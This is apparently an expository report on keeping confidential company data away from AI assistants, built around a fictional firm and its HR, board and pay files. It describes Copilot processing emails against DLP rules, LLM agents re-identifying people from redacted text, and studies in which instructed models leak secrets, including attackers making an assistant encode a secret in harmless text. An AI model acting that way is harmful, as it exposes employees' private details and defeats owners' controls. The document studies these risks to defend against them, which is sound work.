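Google lets administrators block Gemini from using files with a particular label, but warns that this restriction doesn't apply to Gemini in Chrome, which can use the web page a person is viewing if they give permission. However, Google also tells administrators in *Gemini in Chrome* that existing data protection controls apply automatically. These statements don't make clear whether Gemini in Chrome can summarise a restricted file that is on the screen, so a company that relies on the restriction should test this as well.

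### The Copilot fault of early 2026

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft's software caused a control on machine reading to fail while the controls on people still worked. Some organisations had labelled emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to stop Copilot from processing them, but Copilot Chat still summarised those in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and emails in other folders did not appear to be affected.

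Microsoft published advisory CW1226324 on 3 February, describing Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", and blamed a "code issue". The Stack, a technology news site that saw Microsoft's log, reported that the company had found the error and begun to deploy a patch within three hours of first logging it. But a week later Microsoft said the problem had begun on 21 January, so Copilot had been processing the emails for nearly two weeks before the company responded. Few people noticed the advisory until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it about two weeks after it was published.

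On 18 February Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users. TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most affected environments by 20 February, and Microsoft later said it had deployed an update to business customers worldwide. Public versions of the advisory did not give the date the error first entered the software, the number of organisations affected or the number of emails Copilot processed. The Stack found it unclear whether 21 January was the date of a faulty update or only of the first complaints, in which case the fault may have lasted longer.

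Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repaired rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content. The site also wondered how Microsoft had missed the fault, since confidential emails end up in Sent Items and the folder seems easy to test.

Microsoft argued in its defense that the users had written the emails themselves. It told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) and other outlets that nobody had gained access to information they "weren't already authorized to see". It conceded that Copilot should have excluded protected content. *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, instead describes "unauthorized access to private emails". This is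 misleading if it suggests that other people read the emails.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* came closer to the point, arguing that Microsoft's defence was true but irrelevant. The users were cleared to read the emails, but the customers' policies forbade the AI to process them, and it did so anyway. Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". That was fair for the access controls, but the DLP policies remained intact only as settings, because the software that should have enforced them had ignored them.

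Microsoft broke its promise that Copilot would not process the emails but, as far as anyone has shown, kept its promise that no unauthorised person would read them. Customers had relied on both, and an organisation may care whether Copilot processes an email even when no unauthorised person can read it. Suppose Halden's company secretary has signed an agreement with a bidder for the smaller factory that forbids Halden to put the bidder's offer into any AI system. He emails the offer to the directors under a confidential label that is meant to stop Copilot processing it. If Copilot later summarises that email from his Sent Items, he learns nothing new, but Halden has broken the agreement.

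Policies should still apply to drafts, even though drafts seem less serious because the author hasn't sent them to anyone. Office 365 for IT Pros argued that "a policy is a policy", but the example of the bidder suggests a better reason, since the agreement would forbid putting the offer into an AI system whether or not the company secretary sent the draft.

Withholding EXTRACT could not have protected the company secretary's emails from this. The person who encrypts an email always has EXTRACT, so Copilot could summarise the emails for him even if none of the directors could use Copilot on them. EXTRACT limits what Copilot may do for a particular reader, so to block Copilot from his own emails as well, he needs a control on the software itself, such as a DLP rule or Double Key Encryption.

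Those two differ in how much he has to trust Microsoft. With a DLP rule, the software can still read an email but is programmed not to use it, and a software error can defeat the rule, as customers found in January. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud business, told The Stack that a customer's security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push". With Double Key Encryption, Microsoft's services can't read the stored email. Most companies would find that too much trouble for everyday email, but it may be reasonable for a few messages about selling a factory.

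### Retyping and photographs

Anyone who can see a page can retype it or photograph it, so a sceptic might say that all this effort is wasted on view-only files. The objection is stronger now because the analyst could photograph the board paper with her phone and have an AI app turn the pictures into text that she can search and copy. Suppliers offer some defences, such as a version of Chrome sold by Google Cloud that can block screenshots of sensitive content and add watermarks to help trace a leak. Blocking screenshots doesn't stop someone from using a phone camera, but the watermark may still show in the picture.

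A view-only permission won't stop someone who is determined to take the text, as the sceptic says, but it can prevent accidental disclosure. Without it, the asking price could appear in Copilot's answer to a general question about the analyst's budget. When EXTRACT is withheld and the gaps are closed, she would have to take the price out of the file herself, knowing that the company secretary has forbidden it.

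The restriction also limits how much she is likely to take. If Halden's board papers run to 40 pages a month, she would need 480 photographs to copy a year of them. At ten seconds each, this would take 80 minutes and be tedious and rather conspicuous, whereas Copilot could draw on the same papers to answer a single question.

The restriction may push people towards something worse. ITPro cites a report by the security company Netskope that almost a third of workers already use AI covertly at work. An analyst with a budget due on Friday who finds Copilot switched off in the board paper may photograph the paper and upload the pictures to an AI app on her own phone. Halden would then have no record of what she did and no control over where the text went. This is a good reason to restrict only the files that need it. The company secretary could also reduce the temptation to get round the restriction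 by sending the analyst the few closing costs her budget requires.

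## Redacted documents

The analyst may only view the board paper, but it is complete. HR's investigation report has gaps where the names of the complainant and witnesses were. Someone who redacts a document may be promising that certain words are absent from the file, that the reader can't learn a certain fact, or that the reader can't identify a certain person. HR can keep one of these promises without keeping the others.

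Suppose HR deleted every name, as well as the words "back injury" from a paragraph about the complainant's sick leave. Two pages later the report mentions her physiotherapist, so the analyst can guess the injury without knowing whose it was. The report also describes the complainant as a woman who packs pumps on the night shift and started in March. If 240 people work at the smaller factory, perhaps 80 work nights, 16 of those are packers, and eight of the packers are women. Probably only one of the eight started in March. With a staff rota and a list of new starters, the analyst could name her without access to the unredacted report.

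*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) distinguishes direct identifiers, such as a name or phone number, from quasi-identifiers, such as an occupation or workplace, which identify someone only in combination. HR removed the direct identifiers and kept the quasi-identifiers because the report would make little sense without them. But Copilot could bring up the report and the rotas together while answering a question about what the complaint might cost.

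### Text left under a black box

Some redactions cover words without removing them. If someone draws a black rectangle over a name in a PDF, the file usually still contains the name, and a reader can copy and paste it elsewhere. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with this fault, and journalists read the hidden passages within hours.

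An assistant makes the mistake more dangerous because it generally reads the text stored in a file, not the page as displayed. It could include the hidden name in an answer, and the analyst might never realise that HR had tried to conceal it. SharePoint normally keeps earlier versions of a file, so HR should redact a separate copy and share only that. Deleting the text, then searching the finished file for the names, would catch most such errors.

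Correct deletion doesn't prevent inference, which means working out protected information from information one is allowed to see.

### Where the missing information comes from

The text around a redaction often reveals most of what was removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran interview transcripts through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds and masks names, places and similar items. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. The details that identified people were mostly ordinary phrases with few names to mask, such as a description of a job combined with a project and a time period.

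Writing style is another clue, especially if HR quotes witnesses word for word. The analyst may have years of emails from the same people, and a model could compare the spelling and favourite expressions in those emails with the quotations. However, style has contributed less than content to recent results. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on what people wrote about, and suggest adding style as future work.

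Outside knowledge seems to matter most for restoring redacted text. Charpentier and Lison built a system that searches background documents for relevant passages and has a language model fill in the gaps one by one. They tested it on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which human annotators had marked the identifying details for masking. With no background documents, the system restored about 1% of the masked items exactly. With legal summaries and reports, it restored 11%, and when the background documents included the original judgment, the better of two models restored 66%.

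A follow-up paper, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), compared an ordinary model with a version trained to reason at length. Reasoning helped mainly when the originals were available, raising the share of items restored from 48.7% to 57.2%. Without the originals, the share rose only from 14.5% to 15.3%.

Halden's assistant can't open HR's original report for the analyst, but it can open emails, calendars and rotas that the people in the report wrote or appeared in during the same weeks. These files probably reveal more than a published case summary but less than the original report.

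### Two releases of one memo

A reader may also find a second version of the same document with different redactions. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) gives the example of a classified message from 1987, sent by William Cockell to Colin Powell, who both worked on national security at the White House. The US government released it twice.

In one version of the message, the censor left in a remark that something had led to a discussion of restructuring Egypt's debt for American weapons, but removed what it was. In the other, the censor removed the references to Egypt but left in a question about whether one or both of the American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear. A couple of years earlier, the *Washington Post* had reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. From these three pieces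 of information, Rollings and Oard concluded that the message discussed how debt relief might persuade Egypt to let nuclear-powered ships through the canal.

Each censor's decisions would have been reasonable if there had been only one version. Halden could make the same mistake if HR sent the analyst a report without names and the factory manager the same report without dates or shifts, and the analyst's assistant could search both copies. Rollings and Oard consider this kind of leak fairly easy to prevent, because software can find earlier redactions of a document and show them to the next reviewer. Checking a document against everything else that is already public is much harder.

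They tested how well software could help with that harder task. They took 4,000 questions whose answers require combining facts from different Wikipedia passages, and treated each answer as a secret. Each question came with ten paragraphs. Nine represented information already public, and one represented a document awaiting release. The software could delete one sentence from that document.

The strongest system, a specialised question-answering program called Beam Retriever, worked out 2,722 of the secrets when nothing was deleted. Deleting one sentence could stop it in only 639 of those cases. In the other 2,083, it still found the answer, sometimes because the public paragraphs alone were enough. A deletion that stopped one system often failed against another. The deletions that stopped GPT-4o protected fewer than half of the 639 secrets from Beam Retriever.

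These "secrets" were Wikipedia facts, which GPT-4o had probably seen in training. A real censor can also delete more than one sentence, and the models are now old. But the poor transfer between systems is a problem for anyone who plans to check a redaction with a single model.

### Naming people from text without names

Researchers measure re-identification by precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of all the people in the test whom it identifies correctly. A system that correctly identifies one person in a hundred and makes no guesses about the rest has perfect precision and 1% recall.

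*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of whether language models could infer personal attributes, such as location or income, from a person's writing. It found that models could do this on a new scale and that ordinary text anonymisation did not prevent it. In one well-known example, a writer complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and a model can infer from this that she lives in Melbourne.

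Naming the person was harder. In *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus gave several models 7,673 anonymised rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, and the models identified one person. GPT-4, which was given only the 50 most promising cases, refused to guess. The researchers concluded that the risk was minimal for the time being, and *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still summarised the result that way.

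In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Nyffenegger and colleagues used seven rulings in which they had already identified the people by hand from newspaper articles. A search program gave GPT-4 passages from a collection that included those articles, and GPT-4 identified five of the seven, although it gave only one full name. This experiment was a better guide to later developments because the models had previously lacked relevant documents, which assistants now retrieve themselves.

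By 2026, researchers could have the model do the searching. Lermen and colleagues took the accounts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the identifications it made were correct. It cost between $1 and $4 per person.

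Lermen and colleagues also tried to find the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 candidates. When set to guess only if it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time, their system found 45.1% of the accounts. A method adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix film ratings found 0.1%. The team concluded that "practical obscurity", the phrase Justice Stevens had used about rap sheets, no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms.

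The newest large study, published by Wen and Li in October 2026, used 822 invented interviews about work. They based each interview on a real person who had answered questions publicly on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model set-ups each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run without a supplier's safeguards.

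An assistant may also identify someone without being asked to. Wen and Li cite a 2026 study by Ko and colleagues in which agents worked out identities as a by-product of harmless analysis. Halden's analyst could therefore ask only about the cost of the complaint and still get an answer that connects the complaint to a named packer.

Once an assistant has a person's name, it can find out much more about them. In May 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a profiling agent in *Profiling for Pennies*. The agent started with each person's name and employer or university, so the experiment did not test the unmasking of anonymous text. For 30 computer scientists, the agent running on GPT-4o found about 70 facts per person in five minutes, 92% of them correct. Human experts found 15 in 18 minutes, all correct. Chen and colleagues describe academics as a worst case because so much about them is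 public, but the agent did nearly as well on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, about half of them scholars. It inferred one volunteer's weekly commute, family home location and likely income bracket from their posts about cafes and restaurants.

In a redacted report, correctly guessing a missing name can expose other redacted details too. If the analyst's assistant identified the complainant, it could then search for her sick leave records, and deleting the words "back injury" would do little to keep her injury private.

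### Wrong guesses and easy targets

These experiments probably overstate the danger to an average person. Lermen and colleagues needed to know the right answers, so they used people who had chosen to link their accounts. Such people may be careless about what else they reveal. Wen and Li's subjects had also publicised themselves. When Wen and Li searched for matches to 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had released without names, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%.

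Three of Wen and Li's models also identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without a web search, from what the models had learned in training. A night-shift packer in a pump factory is unlikely to appear in a model's training data, so this part of the risk hardly applies to her. Charpentier and Lison warn of a similar problem with their court judgments, which are publicly available in full.

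Small candidate pools make a test easier too. In another of Charpentier and Lison's experiments, the system had to match invented clinical notes to the right patient from a list of 85. Given only the masked note, it included the patient in its ten best guesses 57% of the time, rising to around 80% when it could search the hospital's other notes, including those about the same patient. Ten random picks would include the patient 12% of the time. The researchers also suspect that the invented notes contained clues that real ones wouldn't.

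In an office, however, a small pool of candidates is realistic. The complainant is one of 240 people, and the assistant can search their employer's files. None of these teams tested an assistant on a real company's documents. The hospital experiment comes closest, and it suggests that a short list of candidates and related records can make up for a person's lack of fame.

The same fact affects how far a reader should trust a guess. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision falls when many of the people a system is looking for aren't among its candidates. Suppose the system names 50 of every 100 people on its list correctly and five wrongly, and also names someone for five of every 100 people who aren't on the list. If everyone is on the list, 50 of its 55 guesses are right, a precision of 91%. If only 100 people out of 1,000 are on it, the system makes 50 correct guesses and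 50 wrong ones, and precision falls to 50%. A complainant at Halden is almost certainly on the staff list, so a guess there is more reliable than one about a stranger on the internet.

Wrong guesses also do harm. Wen and Li found that when a search had returned the right name but the model chose a different answer, it named a specific innocent person in 81.6% of cases. Models' confidence ratings help identify wrong guesses, but not uniformly. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, keeping only guesses the model rated "High" or "Very High" raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 97% of the time on guesses it rated "Very High" but only 44% of the time on those it rated "High".

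If Copilot gave the analyst the wrong name, she might treat a colleague as a troublemaker or mention the name to someone else. HR would struggle to correct her, because telling her it was not that woman would narrow the list of suspects from eight to seven.

### Rewriting the clues

If blacking out names leaves too many clues, a model could find and rewrite those too. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built AURA, a system that does this. It uses a model with web search to look for details in an interview that could identify the speaker. It then masks those passages, writes several vaguer replacements and chooses the version that reveals the least. If versions tie, it picks the one that loses the least useful content.

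Li and colleagues tested it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews, each of which an agent had previously linked to a specific person or small group. Three models then tried to identify the speakers again. To measure how useful the rewritten text remained, the team counted how many pairs of facts a reader could still recover from it. Each pair combined something about the speaker's background with something the speaker had said.

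| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which masks names and similar items | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model with a short instruction | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a fixed list of eight personal attributes | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with the attributes extended for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
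| Replacing words at random under a strict mathematical privacy guarantee | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA therefore lost about a quarter of the useful content. The method with the fixed list lost more and protected speakers less, which suggests that it helps to look for the odd details that make one person recognisable. AURA does not guarantee anonymity, though, and one of the three models still identified six or seven speakers.

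A loss of a quarter may be acceptable to a researcher studying hundreds of interviews, but it could ruin an investigation report. If "the night of 3 March" becomes "one evening in spring", the supervisor accused of bullying can't show that he was on holiday. The analyst needs much less detail than he does, so HR could prepare a vaguer version for her. HR would then have two versions of the report in circulation, as with the Cockell memo, and would need to check them against each other.

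Wen and Li tried replacing identifying details with plausible false ones. On 143 interviews where at least one model had been able to identify the person, this cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, while Presidio's masking cut it to 62.0%. Some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. HR could hardly use this method, because it would put false statements into the record of an investigation.

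In the same study, Wen and Li also tested a more practical method, which only deletes text. They trained a small model on records of how other models had identified people, and used it to choose which phrases to delete. Deleting those phrases, 2.64% of the text, reduced average accuracy to 35.1%. This is almost as effective as inserting false details, and it adds nothing false to the document.

Telling the assistant not to identify anyone is easier than any of this, but less dependable. In Wen and Li's test, such an instruction reduced average accuracy to 21.6%, the lowest figure. But the models varied widely, and one still named somebody in 139 of 143 cases. Of the answers that withheld a name, 58% gave the person's job, institution or other distinguishing details, which could be enough for a colleague to recognise her. Chen and colleagues found that a similar instruction almost never stopped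 their profiling agent, which divides the work into small steps that look harmless.

### Testing a redaction before release

HR could also test its redaction before sending the report by trying to recover what it hid. Nyffenegger and colleagues urged courts to do this regularly before publishing rulings, comparing it to companies hiring experts to break into their computer systems. Charpentier and Lison propose their gap-filling system for the same purpose. If a model can restore a masked detail or name the complainant, the report isn't ready, and HR can check which passages made that possible.

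The test has to use the recipient's access. If an HR officer used her own account to ask Copilot who the complainant was, the answer would not show whether the analyst could find out, because her account can open the original report. She would need a test account with the same permissions as the analyst's, so that Copilot searched the rotas, calendars and old folders that the analyst can reach. Such an account is sensitive, and Halden would have to limit who could use it.

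She should also use more than one model. Li and colleagues recommend this for any release of anonymised text, and Rollings and Oard's results show why. In Wen and Li's sample, Presidio's masking prevented many individual attempts to identify the speaker, but at least one model succeeded in 85.3% of the interviews. HR should count the redaction as a failure if any model succeeds, because HR can't control which one a reader will use.

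A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, and it becomes weaker with time. When GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, used web search on the same 143 interviews before any masking, it identified 42.0% of the speakers. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1%. The analyst may also gain access to new files next year, while the report is still in her mailbox. HR could repeat the test when Halden changes its assistant or gives finance access to more staff records, and could set an expiry date on the analyst's access to the report. For a complaint this sensitive in a factory this small, HR may find that any useful account of events would identify the complainant, and may have to send only the expected cost of a settlement.

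## Summary-only access

If HR sent the analyst only the expected cost of a settlement, she would have summary-only access to the complaint, because she would learn the result without seeing the report it was based on. She already has this kind of access to Halden's pay survey, where she sees only the averages.

When someone in HR writes a summary for the analyst, it discloses a limited amount. If it contains 40 averages, HR can check them all before sending it. The analyst may combine them with other things she knows, but to get another average she has to ask a person, who may wonder why she wants it.

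An assistant that can read the survey itself has no such limit. Copilot wouldn't read it for the analyst, because she can't open it herself. But suppose HR builds its own assistant to handle requests for figures. It can read every salary, but HR has told it to give only summaries. The analyst can now ask for as many different averages as she likes. Computer scientists were studying this problem in the 1970s, in databases that answered statistical questions.

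### Working backwards from averages

Suppose she asks for the average pay of Halden's ten senior managers, which is £95,000, and then for the average of the nine who work at the larger factory, which is £94,000. The ten earn £950,000 between them and the nine earn £846,000, so the tenth, who runs the smaller factory, earns £104,000. Both answers are summaries, and each covers at least nine people.

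*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) applies the same subtraction to the only female professor in an engineering department. It also describes a form of summary-only access in a hospital database, which lets doctors open a patient's records but gives administrators only statistics.

Totals can reveal individual data even when no two groups differ by just one person. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) describes nine political donors and a user who can ask only for the total from donors with something in common, such as their industry, party or region. Each of the 12 possible totals covers three donors, but the user can treat the totals as equations with nine unknowns and solve them to find every donor's exact contribution.

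Dobkin and colleagues concluded that ordinary access control couldn't solve the problem. Access control distinguishes between reading a file and changing it, but here everyone is only reading. Whether an answer is safe depends on which answers the user already has, and an access control list doesn't record those.

### Limits on questions

One defence is to refuse questions about small groups. HR could set a minimum of five people. It would also have to refuse questions about groups that include nearly everyone, because subtracting the total pay of 899 employees from the total for all 900 reveals the remaining person's salary.

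Users can get around both limits by padding a small group with extra people, a method researchers called a tracker. Suppose Halden has one lawyer and eight buyers. The analyst asks for the total pay of the lawyer and buyers together, then for the total pay of the buyers alone. The difference is the lawyer's salary, and neither question breaks the rule.

Trackers depend on groups that overlap, so a system could limit the overlap instead. Without a limit, the analyst can learn any colleague's salary with two questions, because she knows her own. She asks for the average of herself and nine others, then asks again with the colleague in her place. If the average rises from £61,000 to £62,200, the colleague earns £12,000 more than she does. Dobkin and colleagues proved that limiting overlap greatly increases the number of questions she needs. If every average must cover ten people, and no two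 averages may share more than one person, she needs at least nine averages, and 18 well-chosen ones are enough. HR could cut her off after eight, although two analysts could still pool their answers.

A limit on overlap also blocks most legitimate queries. For example, a user who has the total pay of all staff can't ask for the total pay of women. Denning and Schlörer therefore dismissed the limit as having "no practical interest". They were more hopeful about a program that kept a record of every answer and refused any question that would reveal someone's exact figure. But a user could still work out an approximate salary, or the combined salary of two people. If the user was one of the two, they could subtract their own salary to get the other person's.

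These methods relied on a formal query language, in which software could determine exactly which records a question covered. Halden's employees would ask about "the night packers", "the people on line two" or "everyone Mark supervises". An assistant would have to recognise that these are nearly the same group before it could apply any rule about overlap.

### Noise and reconstruction

Another defence is to make each answer slightly wrong. Denning and Schlörer thought that a little noise, combined with simple limits on group size, would be secure enough for many purposes. They knew that a user could repeat a question and average the answers until the noise cancelled out, so they wanted equivalent questions to get identical answers. Ensuring this is also difficult when people ask in plain English.

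In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed how much noise a database must add to its answers to protect individual records. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result. For example, a user might know everything about Halden's 900 employees except who has filed a grievance. She can ask how many people in any group have filed one, but each answer may be off by up to 45 people, or 5% of the workforce. If she asks about every possible group and writes down any list of names that matches every answer to within 45, the list will be right about at least 80% of the staff.

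To see why, suppose her list left out more than 90 people who had filed grievances. One of her questions was about exactly those people. The true count is over 90 and the count on her list is zero. No answer can be within 45 of both, so her list could not have fit the answers. By the same reasoning, she wrongly included at most 90 people, so she is wrong about at most 180 of the 900.

Nobody could ask about every possible group drawn from 900 people, because there are 2^900 of them. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version, in which the number of random questions needed grows only in proportion to the number of people. It works if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is 30 for Halden. An assistant whose counts were always correct to within two or three people could therefore eventually reveal most of the list. A textbook by Cynthia Dwork and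 Aaron Roth states the general rule: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to published statistics. Researchers at the US Census Bureau claimed they could reconstruct individual records from the 2010 census tables and, with an accurate outside file of names, re-identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, replied that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, and that each gives people different identities. He disputes whether the census tables contained enough answers to narrow the possibilities. This doesn't affect Dinur and Nissim's theorem, which covers cases where the user has asked enough questions that every list fitting the answers is mostly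 right. HR controls how many tables it publishes, but an assistant with no limit on questions would keep supplying answers until the user had enough.

### A budget for disclosure

Dinur and Nissim's work led to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone's data can affect what a system releases. Take two versions of the pay survey, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A system M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

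Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) measures how much the system may disclose, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, including someone's salary can make any answer at most about 11% more likely when ε is 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1.

Epsilon works as a budget because the privacy losses from separate answers add up. If HR sets a total of 1 and each answer uses 0.1, the assistant must stop after ten answers, no matter who asks or how cleverly they phrase their questions. This also deals with pooling, provided that all users share one budget.

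The system keeps to the budget by adding random noise, and it adds more when one person could affect the answer more. Suppose nobody at Halden earns over £200,000. With an ε of 1, a standard method would add an average error of about £220 to the mean pay of all 900 employees. For the ten senior managers, the average error would be about £20,000, which makes the figure useless. The method is working as intended, because an accurate mean of ten salaries would reveal a lot about each one.

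NIST describes differential privacy as a relatively mature technology that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used successfully, but that lacks common standards. This is a particular problem for assistants that answer questions from documents. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) surveys five such systems and finds that three mainly use a privacy budget (ε) of 10, which allows one document to make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely. Zhang found no justification for that figure in the papers on those three systems, except that the methods start to become useful there. In some of the systems, the budget covers only one answer, so a hundred answers could bring the total to 1,000.

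Another difficulty is that these systems protect individual documents rather than people. If a patient has 20 records and each has an ε of 10, the general guarantee for the patient weakens to an ε of 200. Citations remove the protection because they reveal that the cited document is in the collection. Listing sources, as Copilot does, helps users check its answers but would be incompatible with the guarantee.

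*Private-RAG* (2025) describes a system that tracks the total privacy loss from many questions and stops before it exceeds the privacy budget. Zhang explains that each document has its own budget, and the system stops using a document when its budget runs out. At the strictest setting, a document relevant to one question in a hundred has an even chance of lasting about 70 questions. A document relevant to one question in four has an even chance of lasting fewer than three, so the system would stop using Halden's most useful documents first.

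### Why free text is harder

A simpler budget would limit the number of answers. Salaries from £0 to £102,400 fall into 1,024 bands, each £100 wide. If the analyst asks whether a colleague earns at least £51,200, either answer leaves 512 bands. If she keeps halving the range, ten questions give her the salary to within £100, even though each answer only places it above or below some figure. If HR allowed only four such questions, 64 bands would remain.

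This calculation works because HR knows what the secret is and how many values it could have, but HR knows neither for a written answer. Suppose the assistant writes that a supervisor is "well paid for the smaller factory, though not compared with her predecessor". A stranger may learn almost nothing from this, but someone who remembers what the predecessor earned could work out the salary. A 200-word answer might contain dozens of such clues about several people.

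In *PIMENTO*, Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) argue that free text has no obvious unit to protect, since sensitive information can spread across sentences, appear in a paraphrase, or emerge only when harmless facts are combined. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) reports a proposal to make each secret the unit, so that adding or removing one would hardly change the output, but calls it unrealistic at present because software would have to recognise what counts as a secret and where it begins and ends.

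Researchers have worked around the problem for questions about large collections. Sadia and colleagues convert the text into a database, translate each question into a formal query, and add noise to the resulting count. This restores the exact groups that the older methods needed, but it depends on correct translation, and their system chose the best query in 75.3% of test cases. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, measures how much the records concern each topic in a fixed list, then adds noise. The language model writes up only these noisy results and never receives the records, so it cannot leak details from them.

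Halden could use either method to find out what its staff complain about most, but neither would give the analyst the gist of the board paper. If the protected unit is a document, differential privacy requires that an answer be nearly as likely without that document as with it. An accurate summary of one paper can't meet that condition, because it depends entirely on the paper.

### Secrets in a model's input

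HR's assistant would probably rely on a cruder method, an instruction not to reveal individual salaries. The salaries would still be in the model's input while it wrote about something else. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether a model in this position can leak a secret without stating it.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories with different secrets and chose which one belonged to a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another version, the model writing the story had to avoid any theme or image connected with the word.

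| Model that wrote the stories | Correct choices when told not to reveal the word | Correct choices when told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

No story contained the secret word. The low scores on the right are also leaks, because a reader who is wrong 91% of the time can be right 91% of the time by choosing the other story. When told to avoid all associations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret word was "lighthouse". The stricter instruction did make the word much harder to name outright. The guessing models named it in 45 of 210 attempts before the change and two of 210 after.

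How much leaked depended on how much freedom the writer had. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because Claude Opus wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama clearly leaked. Holtzman and West used single words and creative writing, and they ran no formal test with human readers. A budget note is closer to an essay than to a story, so their results are weak evidence about office work.

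*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) used secrets that look more like business data. The researchers gave eight models a random number to protect and asked for unrelated things, such as a list of numbers of the same length. All eight refused to reveal the secret when asked directly. The researchers then used secrets they had chosen to train a small model on each model's answers, and tested whether the small model could recover secrets it hadn't seen.

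Every two-digit secret was recovered from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, the recovery rate was 82% for Claude Opus and 44% for Gemini, while a random guess would be right one time in 10,000. For eight-digit secrets, 41% of individual digits were recovered correctly from Gemini, against 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more. These are the best results over many kinds of request, and open-ended requests revealed almost nothing.

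Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the models leak because they avoid the number. If a model protecting 47 repeatedly lists two-digit numbers and always leaves out 47, the omission reveals it. When the input contained several numbers, the team could recover only the one the model had to protect. Firmer instructions could also increase the leakage. With Claude Opus, the team recovered individual digits at chance level under a terse instruction, but at a rate of 64% under a long, emphatic policy. Gemini leaked heavily however the team worded the instruction.

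The team also tested personal facts of the kind assistants store about users, such as a health condition. A trained classifier used Claude Opus's routine writing to predict whether a given fact had been in the input. It detected 64% of the facts that were present and falsely flagged 32% of those that weren't. A model that only looked for explicit mentions detected 8% and falsely flagged about 2%. The test covered one invented user, and the classifier detected whether a fact was present but didn't recover its details.

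An ordinary colleague wouldn't mount this attack, because it requires knowing which model the company uses, querying it many times beforehand, and knowing what form the secret takes. Fairoze and colleagues showed that someone who can send instructions to an assistant can make it encode a secret in harmless-looking text. This worked on test assistants built on Claude Opus and Gemini. The researchers didn't test free-text secrets, such as the reason for a dismissal. For HR, the analyst's subtraction is the more likely problem, but the experiments are a good reason not to treat a secrecy instruction as a permission. If the assistant has only the 40 averages in its input, neither the analyst nor an attacker can extract any other fact from it.

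### Which label a summary should carry

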